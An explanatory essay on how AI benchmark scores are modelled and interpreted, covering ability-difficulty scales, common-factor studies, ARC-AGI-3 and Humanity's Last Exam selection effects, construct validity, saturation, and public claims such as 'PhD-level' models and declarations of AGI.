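A model of ability 0 scores much as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in March 2026, when it got 94.3% on GPQA Diamond and 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. If its ability rises by 8, its score on the hard test climbs from 0.7% to 95.3%, while its score on the easy test gains less than 5 points. The improvement on the hard test looks sudden even if ability grows steadily and the model gains no new faculty at any stage. Raising ability from 0 to 2 adds only 4 points on that test, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds 46.

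The basic formula doesn't account for guessing or faulty questions. With guessing, the curve should start at 25% on four-option questions like those in GPQA Diamond, and faulty questions may keep it from reaching 100%.

### Estimating the values from overlapping results

A single score can't separate ability from difficulty, because a low score may come from a weak model or a hard test. Overlapping results make it possible to separate the two. If models A and B take one benchmark, and B and C take another, all three models can be compared through B.

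Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. A program started with equal abilities and difficulties, then adjusted all the values together until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, at 0. They also fixed its slope at 1.

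GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, even as scores on individual benchmarks went from near zero to saturation. The rise may have sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but the detection method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

The ability estimates also help to predict a measure outside the scale, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone.

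Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *Methodology* explains that the index now uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best estimate. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model against these two.

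Two benchmarks in the index can have the same difficulty but very different slopes. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI-1 has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08. A model whose ability on the index rises from 140 to 150 would go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI-1, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI-1 would overestimate the improvement.

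The index has no natural unit like the metre. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, because the assumptions behind the formula determine the size of the intervals. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them, so claims that progress has doubled in speed depend on the curve as well as the data.

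### Why scores near zero say little about difficulty

Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Nearly all scores on these benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve, where large differences in ability barely change the score.

ARC-AGI-3 was in this position at launch. Gemini's 0.37% implies that the slope times the gap between ability and difficulty was about −5.6. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI-1, Gemini was 27 index points below the benchmark's difficulty, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If the slope was twice as steep, the gap was 13 points. The score fits both cases equally well, so nobody could have used it to predict when models would reach 50%. The squared penalty for extra moves would tend to make the slope steeper.

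Epoch AI partly accounts for this problem by including a model in the index only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common range, fall between 10% and 90%.

### How much a common factor explains

If one ability determined all benchmark scores, models that did well on one benchmark would do well on the others. Researchers test this with factor analysis and principal component analysis, which look for a few underlying dimensions that account for the differences between models.

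Recent studies agree that one dimension explains more of the variance in benchmark scores than any other, but they disagree on how much. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half.

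Epoch AI's data covered a wider range of tasks, including video, computer use and games, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. The share of variation in scores that the main dimension explains therefore depends on which benchmarks a study includes. Ability will look more uniform if the benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics and code than if they are more varied.

Some of the remaining variation has a recognisable pattern. Epoch AI's second dimension picked out models that were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five models on it were all Anthropic's. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, and that Google's models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images.

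Studies also find different numbers of dimensions. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the number depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Zhu kept only factors larger than those expected in random data, and just one qualified.

Zhu also predicted each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid work and multi-step tasks, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance. A version with three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. With the simple average, the typical error was still almost half the typical spread of scores among the models, so a general index is a rough guide to how a model will do on a particular kind of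 task.

### Whether a common factor is a common ability

Children with larger feet tend to know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Benchmark scores could be correlated for a similar reason. Each year companies add more data and computing power, improve their training methods, and work on many skills at once.

Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the main factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. This change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead. According to Zhu's summary, this lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48 in an older set of open models.

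Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation of the common factor from a "contingent" one. In the deep explanation, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In the contingent explanation, each skill takes separate work, but companies work on all of them because customers want them all, so the scores still rise together. The scores would look similar under both explanations. Epoch AI regards Claude's pattern of scores as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's emphasis on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

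If the deep explanation is right, general progress would have been enough to raise models' ARC-AGI-3 scores from near zero. If the contingent explanation is right, developers had to work on exploration and planning, even if they never used an ARC game.

### Two models in reverse order

If every slope is positive, the one-scale formula predicts that the model with the higher ability will score higher on every benchmark, apart from chance variation. The following scores from ARC Prize's results table can be used to test this prediction.

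| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9 | 72.4 |

GPT-5.6 beat Sonnet 5.5 by almost 9 points on ARC-AGI-2, or about ten puzzles, and lost by 65 points on ARC-AGI-3. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores probably come from different harnesses, so this reversal is not clear evidence that the prediction failed. GPT-5.6's score comes from what is now the Standard harness. Sonnet 5.5's score has no label in the table, but ARC Prize published it after introducing the Provider Adapter harness. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon have known scores in both harnesses, and the table shows their Provider Adapter scores, which are higher. Sonnet 5.5's score is therefore probably from the Provider Adapter harness too.

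ARC-AGI-2 doesn't have this problem. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, models receive each puzzle and return an answer grid, without tools or an agent harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol has no official score in the Provider Adapter harness, but its 38.3% on the public games in OpenAI's July experiment suggests roughly 22% on the semi-private ones. With that estimate, Sonnet 5.5's lead shrinks from 65 points to about 50, and using Sol's public score instead would still leave a lead of 34. The two models probably do swap places, but the evidence compares an estimate for Sol with an unlabelled score for Sonnet 5.5.

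Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 are easier to compare because ARC Prize tested both in July with the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the 30.2% comes from the high effort setting, at which the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 5 was five puzzles behind GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2, which could be chance, but 22 points ahead on ARC-AGI-3. Two models of nearly equal ability should not differ so much on one benchmark. However, ARC Prize may have tested GPT-5.6 through an older interface with fewer features, so this comparison may not be entirely fair either.

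### The ARC results as a whole

A striking pair can misrepresent the overall pattern. ARC Prize's table has 19 entries from between July and November with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. A common scale therefore predicts most of the order, even though the entries use a mix of harnesses. But the correlation could also arise because later models usually did better on both tests.

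The harness affects even the order of the leading models. Scores in both harnesses are known for four models. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the four, followed by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. They finished in the same order on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness, but in the Standard harness Fable moved from third to first. The matching order could be luck, because the differences in both the ARC-AGI-2 and Provider Adapter scores are small, but the comparison still shows that a harness can create an apparent difference in ability. To use the one-scale formula properly, a researcher would have to treat the two harnesses as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty.

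Changes over time are harder to fit with the formula. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. If ARC-AGI-3 had ARC-AGI-1's slope, this rise would require a gain of 14 index points in eight weeks, more than two-thirds of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A steeper slope would reduce the gain required. But GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's general index was unchanged, which suggests that the model improved mainly at something that ARC-AGI-3 measures and most other benchmarks don't, unless the Artificial Analysis index was near its own ceiling.

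### Why people don't fit on the same scale

In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far above skilled non-experts on GPQA's science questions but far below ordinary testers on ARC-AGI-3's games.

No single value for people's ability can fit both results, because it would have to be below Gemini's on one test and above it on the other. A difference in difficulty can explain why Gemini did so much better at science questions than at games, but not why people did the reverse. Keeping a single scale means leaving people off it and accepting that tests that are hard for models are not always hard for people.

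*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to fit both groups by giving each test-taker four abilities and adding them up with different weights for each benchmark. One ability, which the post calls fluid intelligence, mainly affects scores on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test. Another mainly affects scores on science questions, including GPQA. The other two cover long computer tasks and older question-answering tests.

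The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than the single index did. But the test-takers included people, so part of the improvement may come from fitting people rather than from differences between models. Scores were also available for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. The researchers could get a single set of four abilities only by adding the assumptions that experts were at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that new versions of a model usually improved on old ones.

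### The case for a distinct ability

ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 measured "passive fluid intelligence", while ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model adapts in an unfamiliar environment. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle supplies all the evidence at the start, and the solver only has to find the rule. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player also has to decide which evidence to collect. ARC Prize divides the task into exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning and carrying out moves. Chollet's theory gives a reason to distinguish learning in unfamiliar environments from skill at familiar tasks.

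A factor study can't reveal an ability that none of its benchmarks test. Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and various kinds of work, but not unfamiliar games, so a dominant factor among them doesn't show whether exploration is a separate ability. Models such as Inkling 2 Small did well on ARC-AGI-2 and scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, but this is also inconclusive, because the same pattern would appear if ARC-AGI-3 were simply harder.

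### What pattern of scores would decide

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test many models from around the same time in one harness, on benchmarks where most of them score well above 0% and well below 100%. They would also need other tests of exploration that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3. They could then predict each model's ARC-AGI-3 score from its results on tests without exploration, and see which models did better or worse than predicted.

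If the benchmarks differ only in difficulty, the prediction errors should be no larger than chance would produce. If ARC-AGI-3 measures a distinct ability, a model that scores higher than predicted on it should also do so on the other exploration tests. If a company has trained its model for this kind of game, the model should do unusually well on ARC-AGI-3 and similar puzzles but gain little on exploration tests in other formats.

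The Decoder reported that Opus 5 made a smaller gain on the Witness puzzles. This limited evidence fits practice with a particular format better than a broad new ability to explore.

Zhu proposes a similar procedure for any new benchmark. The first step is to adjust all the scores for release date and check whether the new benchmark forms a factor separate from the general one. The second is to hide the new benchmark's scores and check whether several factors predict them better than a single average does. Zhu notes that the second step needs related benchmarks in the set, and that a test of a completely new ability has to be compared with an outside measure, such as performance on a real task. The 19 entries in ARC Prize's table are too few for this analysis, and they use a mix of harnesses.

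Even a perfect set of scores would not show whether Epoch AI's deep or contingent explanation is right, because companies train for many skills at once. To test this, a developer could give one of two copies of a model extra training only on exploratory games, then compare both copies on coding, science questions and unfamiliar software. Improvement in all of these areas would support the deep explanation, while improvement only in games would support the contingent one.

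## How questions are chosen and what a score is evidence for

The difficulty of a benchmark depends partly on which questions its makers reject. In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions. They included only questions that leading models had failed, so those models were bound to score close to zero at first.

### Humanity's Last Exam

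Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and made every writer whose question was accepted a co-author of the paper (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The questions cover more than a hundred subjects. One is about how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

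Writers first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other versions of o1 if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these, and the organisers chose the final set.

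At launch GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They scored above zero mainly because models don't always give the same answer twice. Filtering questions can greatly lower a score. Suppose a model reliably gets 60% of the submitted questions right and has a 5% chance on each of the others. It would score 62% on the full set. If the organisers kept only the questions it had just failed, the same model would score 5% on those.

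The launch scores were still somewhat informative, because models that weren't used to filter the questions also did badly. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and on the text-only questions DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%. The questions were therefore hard for that whole generation of models. But the filter makes it unfair to compare models used in it with models that weren't. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8%, slightly below R1, but most questions could enter the exam only if o1 had failed them, and R1 wasn't used in the filter.

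The filter also distorts the confidence results. The models had to state their confidence in each answer, and all of them were far more confident than accurate. A model that is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, but only the 20 questions it got wrong can enter the exam, and on those it looks very overconfident. Some of the measured overconfidence therefore came from how Phan and colleagues picked the questions, though they treated it as a sign that models make things up.

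Later models were not used to filter the questions, so their scores are better evidence, although their developers could see the published questions. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5. In summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Fable 5's entry lists Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so the older model may have answered some of the questions.

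Tools raise the score further. According to a digest of Anthropic's model card, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and used another model to check the transcripts for answers copied from such sites.

### Wrong answers in the key

A filter that keeps only the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question appears to be hard. If 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key and models solve 80% of the 95 sound ones, then 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones pass the filter. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers were supposed to catch these, but they did not have to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

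In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse compared the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the published literature. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The organisers replied that in a sample of 200 questions from the whole exam, experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4%, after the question writers had had a chance to defend their answers. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, rising to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. The organisers argued that one reviewer can easily be mistaken, for instance by not knowing a decades-old paper that settles the matter, which is a good reason to use several. They also pointed out that some answers come from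 the writers' own unpublished experiments, which makes them hard to look up but also prevents outsiders from checking the key.

The organisers had already paid people to report errors, and they announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending. Meanwhile Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up almost three-quarters of the set, but that is not the share with wrong answer keys, because some repairs concerned the written explanations and the uncertain group includes questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle.

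The effect on scores gives a better idea of how much of the exam was faulty. On the corrected version, eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up very roughly a quarter of the exam. That estimate may be too high, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions, which could favour the answers that models tend to give.

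If 15% to 25% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 75% to 85% on the original exam. Fable 5's 55.5% would then be about 20 to 30 points below that score, a smaller gap than the 44.5 points separating it from 100%.

### What three selection rules guarantee

GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-3 also have selection rules, but theirs depend on how people did.

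| Benchmark | Main condition for keeping a task | Guaranteed about the first human scores | Guaranteed about the first model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | At most one of three non-experts answered correctly, and specialists largely agreed on the answer | At most 33% for those non-experts, and a high score for those specialists | Nothing |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Leading models failed it | Nothing | Near zero for the models in the filter |
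| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two people finished it | Some people can finish every game, but the average could be low | Nothing |

A model's first score on a benchmark tells us something new only if the way the questions were chosen didn't already determine it. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA was new information, as were frontier models' near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. GPT-4o's 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam mostly confirmed that the benchmark's filter had removed questions that models could answer.

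Phan and colleagues nevertheless described the low scores as a gap between models and human experts, without a human score to support this. The comparison is in effect between one model and about 1,000 specialists, each answering only the questions they wrote. A single professor taking the whole exam would probably have done very badly too.

### Construct validity

Even a carefully chosen set of questions may not measure what its makers say it measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability the test is claimed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems whose makers wanted to study informal reasoning.

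A typical GSM8K problem might ask how much change a customer gets after buying three pencils and two notebooks. A model can fail it by misreading the text, choosing the wrong steps or adding incorrectly, but only choosing the wrong steps is clearly a failure of reasoning. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes wouldn't affect its score. A model can also succeed without reasoning if it remembers the answer. When researchers wrote new problems in the same style, models scored significantly lower, which suggests contamination, meaning that the original problems were in their training data. Bean and colleagues concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that its makers needed more evidence to treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

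The same group reviewed how well other benchmarks handle such problems. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine specialists read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks (%) |
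|---|---|
| Defined the ability to be measured | 78.2 |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2 |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4 |
| Used statistical tests or gave uncertainty estimates | 16.0 |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10 |

The low figure for statistics matters most when reading a ranking, because a small lead may be due to chance. The definitions were less useful than the 78.2% figure suggests, because almost half of them covered abilities, such as harmlessness, whose meaning researchers dispute.

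These percentages are approximate. When a second specialist reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers' level of agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3 appeared outside the six conferences or after the period the review covered.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Designers should:

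- define the ability and its parts
- keep unrelated skills out of the score
- choose tasks that represent the whole range
- explain the limits of any reused data
- check for contamination
- use statistics to compare models
- study the errors that models make
- argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what they claim

Some benchmarks reuse competition problems written for students without calculators. The numbers in these problems make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model handles awkward numbers. SWE-bench Verified's tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so its score also reflected unrelated skills. Bean and colleagues accept that some designers can't follow every recommendation, and ask them to say which ones they skipped and why.

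### Can any benchmark test general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued more radically that no benchmark can cover "general" ability, because any dataset is finite and reflects the particular choices of its makers. The title compares such benchmarks to a museum that Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits in a children's book. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but its rooms follow no system, with one for carrots and another for tall things, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

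Raji and colleagues' main examples were ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers treated progress on them as progress towards general vision or general understanding of language. Raji and colleagues argued that a test of a general ability should draw its tasks from a theory of that ability, but that designers had largely used whatever was easy to collect. They did not object to benchmarks for a specific job such as transcribing speech, where one can check whether the test resembles the job.

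This objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize built it around Chollet's theory of intelligence. But a perfect score shows only that a model can learn games like those in the benchmark, and any wider claim needs evidence from other tasks.

The argument is less convincing against a combination of many benchmarks. Scores on a sample of tasks can tell us something about other tasks, whether or not they reflect a single general ability, just as an opinion poll can tell us something about people who weren't polled. For instance, Ho and colleagues' ability estimates helped to predict METR's time horizons.

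### Why researchers use imperfect benchmarks

Raji and colleagues also describe how benchmarks became popular, and this history is a good argument for using them. In the 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA and IBM promoted a common method for research on speech recognition and translation. Competing teams received the same data and task, and a referee scored their systems. Researchers who had been getting new results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Large breakthroughs remained rare, but researchers could see small improvements add up.

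Face recognition had a similar problem before the US government set up a shared database in the 1990s. Few teams had tested their programs on the same pictures, so nobody could make an informed comparison of the programs.

Personal impressions are a poor substitute for benchmarks because one person can't try enough cases. If a model succeeds about half the time, the success rate a user measures on 20 questions has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 1 point on 2,500 questions. The user would almost certainly miss a 4-point improvement that the larger test would detect. Automatic grading also makes the larger test easy to repeat on every new model, whereas three people must examine each piece of work in the Remote Labor Index.

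Errors in the answer key don't remove this advantage if they affect all models about equally. The corrections in *HLE-Verified* raised scores by 7 to 10 points. If each model's gain is in that range, the errors had lowered every model's score by a similar amount and changed the differences between models much less. The test can then still track progress, even though its percentages are wrong.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

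A benchmark can saturate within months. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose more slowly, from 13% to around 55% in about a year and a half, probably in part because some of its answer keys are wrong.

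Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation on 29 of 60 benchmarks and looked for what speeds it up or slows it down. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A benchmark's popularity was not clearly related to saturation once they accounted for its age.

Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly because of how Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation. Chance error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so the same gap between first and fifth place counts as clearer on a longer benchmark. They based the error on the square root of the number of questions to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, so an exam with 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50.

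This choice makes saturation look more common. Suppose the five best models on such an exam all score around 55%, with 5 points between first and fifth. The exam would count as highly saturated on the index. Yet by the usual calculation the standard error of the difference is only 1.4 points, so the lead would be clear, and the models would still have much room to improve. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, 82% of the benchmarks moved to a different one of the five saturation categories, although their order hardly changed. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

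Several popular remedies for saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and avoiding fixed question templates didn't help. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to saturate more slowly than others of the same age. But one of these was ARC-AGI, and models have since scored above 95% on its first two versions, so expert design may only have delayed saturation.

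Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger and harder tests, new questions added regularly, and rules for when to retire a benchmark. ARC Prize and Cognition already replace their tasks as models improve. But scores on the new tasks can't be compared directly with scores on the old ones, so evaluators have to run some of the same models on both.

Saturation can also be good news. If the best models all score near the top of a benchmark that is a valid test of a skill, they have probably mastered that skill. A company that needs a model to do school arithmetic is no worse off if GSM8K no longer distinguishes the leading models.

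## How benchmark scores are used in public claims

Most people hear about benchmark scores through product launches, interviews and news reports, which often don't explain how the tests work. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5 a PhD-level expert in anything. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and days later ARC Prize presented scores below 1% as evidence that it had not. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were debating which measurements companies should use to decide when to hold back more powerful models.

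### "PhD-level" models

Altman told journalists when he introduced GPT-5 that GPT-3 had felt like a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like an expert with a doctorate, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. At the launch event on 7 August 2025, he promised users "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", PBS reported. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called xAI's Grok "better than PhD level in everything".

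OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), uses the phrase "PhD-level intelligence" only in a passage about the model's conversational style and never ties it to a score. But the announcement also lists many benchmark results, and Fortune (2025) summarised them just before quoting Altman, so a reader could easily take the results as the evidence for his remark.

| Test | GPT-5's result | What the test involves |
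|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 88.4% (GPT-5 pro) | Science questions, with a baseline from specialists |
| AIME 2025 | 94.6% | A mathematics competition for American high-school students |
| MMMU | 84.2% | College-level questions with images |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | Fixing problems in Python software |
| HealthBench Hard | 46.2% | Health questions graded by physicians' criteria |
| OpenAI's internal test | Equal to or better than experts in about half the cases | Knowledge work from more than 40 occupations |

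GPQA offers the most direct comparison with people who have doctorates. GPT-5 pro, the version that reasons longest, scored 7 points above the highest expert baseline. That supports a claim about short questions in three sciences. On the internal test, which covers far more kinds of work, GPT-5 did worse than the experts in roughly half the cases. OpenAI's own results therefore contradict the words "in anything". A doctorate also requires original research, which none of these tests required.

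Some test conditions appeared only in the small print. OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified on 477 of its 500 problems, the ones it had validated on its own systems. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been 71.5% instead of 74.9%. That 3.4-point difference would not have changed anyone's general impression of the model, but rival models' scores often differ by less.

The BBC put "PhD level" in quotation marks and presented it as the company's claim. It also quoted the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who suspected that much of the launch was marketing, and its own AI correspondent, who had tried GPT-5 and found it an evolution rather than a revolution. The report gave no benchmark scores, so readers could weigh Altman's impression against other people's but could not tell in which subjects the comparison with experts held.

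### Huang and ARC Prize in March 2026

Huang made his claim on Lex Fridman's podcast. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that Fridman had asked whether AI would be able to start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion within five to 20 years. Huang thought it could do so already: "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. He later put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero.

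Huang's claim therefore depended on a definition of AGI that few researchers share. The table compares his definition with others that Kahn describes and with ARC Prize's.

| Source of the definition | What AGI would have to do |
|---|---|
| Fridman's question to Huang | Build a technology company worth $1 billion |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
| OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft | Be able to generate at least $100 billion in profits |
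| Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues | Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult |
| Google DeepMind researchers | Match the median adult in each of ten mental faculties |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human |

Huang and ARC Prize define AGI so differently that both could have been right. A model might write and promote a hugely popular app, yet take far longer than a person to work out an unfamiliar game. The definition also affects how much a single benchmark can show about AGI. Google DeepMind's researchers describe current models as "jagged", far ahead of most people in some faculties and behind the average person in others, so under their definition one serious weakness is enough to rule out AGI. Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues turned their own definition into a score, and GPT-5, which Altman described as an "expert in anything", got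 57%.

ARC Prize supported its side of the dispute with measurements, while Huang offered only a judgement about what AI could do. But ARC Prize's slogan compared two different things when it set 100% for humans against 0.26% for frontier AI. The 100% meant only that some untrained people had finished each game.

News coverage often left out such details. Kahn's headline reported Huang's declaration and said that nobody agreed on what AGI meant, but the billion-dollar definition appeared only in the article. The article described ARC-AGI-3 without giving a score or explaining the scoring rule. It also called the older grid puzzles still surprisingly difficult for frontier models, although Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 the month before. The Decoder's headline described a $2 million offer for any AI that "matches untrained humans", but under the baseline then in force, a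 model could have matched the typical untrained person and still fallen well short.

The same details were missing in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Alberto told newsletter readers that the model had solved fewer than one in ten games and that people reliably score above 90%. But the 7.8% is not the share of games solved, and OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games. Alberto was right that the model was far behind people under the official conditions, but the comparison made the gap look about twice as wide as it probably was.

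### ARC Prize's statements from April to September

In April ARC Prize published its recordings of people playing the public games. It wrote that AGI would be here "when a system can learn like a human" and cited the recordings as evidence that we "do not yet have AGI".

The recordings show only what people can do, so ARC Prize also needed the models' scores to prove this. If an AGI can learn any skill that people can, then one game that untrained people learn and a model does not is enough to disprove the claim that the model is an AGI. ARC Prize therefore did not have to test every skill.

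ARC Prize had to give the models a fair chance to show what they could learn. GPT-5.5, released that spring, later scored up to 74.8% on ARC-AGI-3's public games when it could run code and keep notes. That is well above the estimate for the average tester, who could do neither. ARC Prize therefore had good evidence about models working without tools, but much weaker evidence about the coding agents that many people were already using.

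In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its maker's own memory features. ARC Prize called this a major milestone and a noticeable step change in what frontier models could do, but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It said it had made clear at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI.

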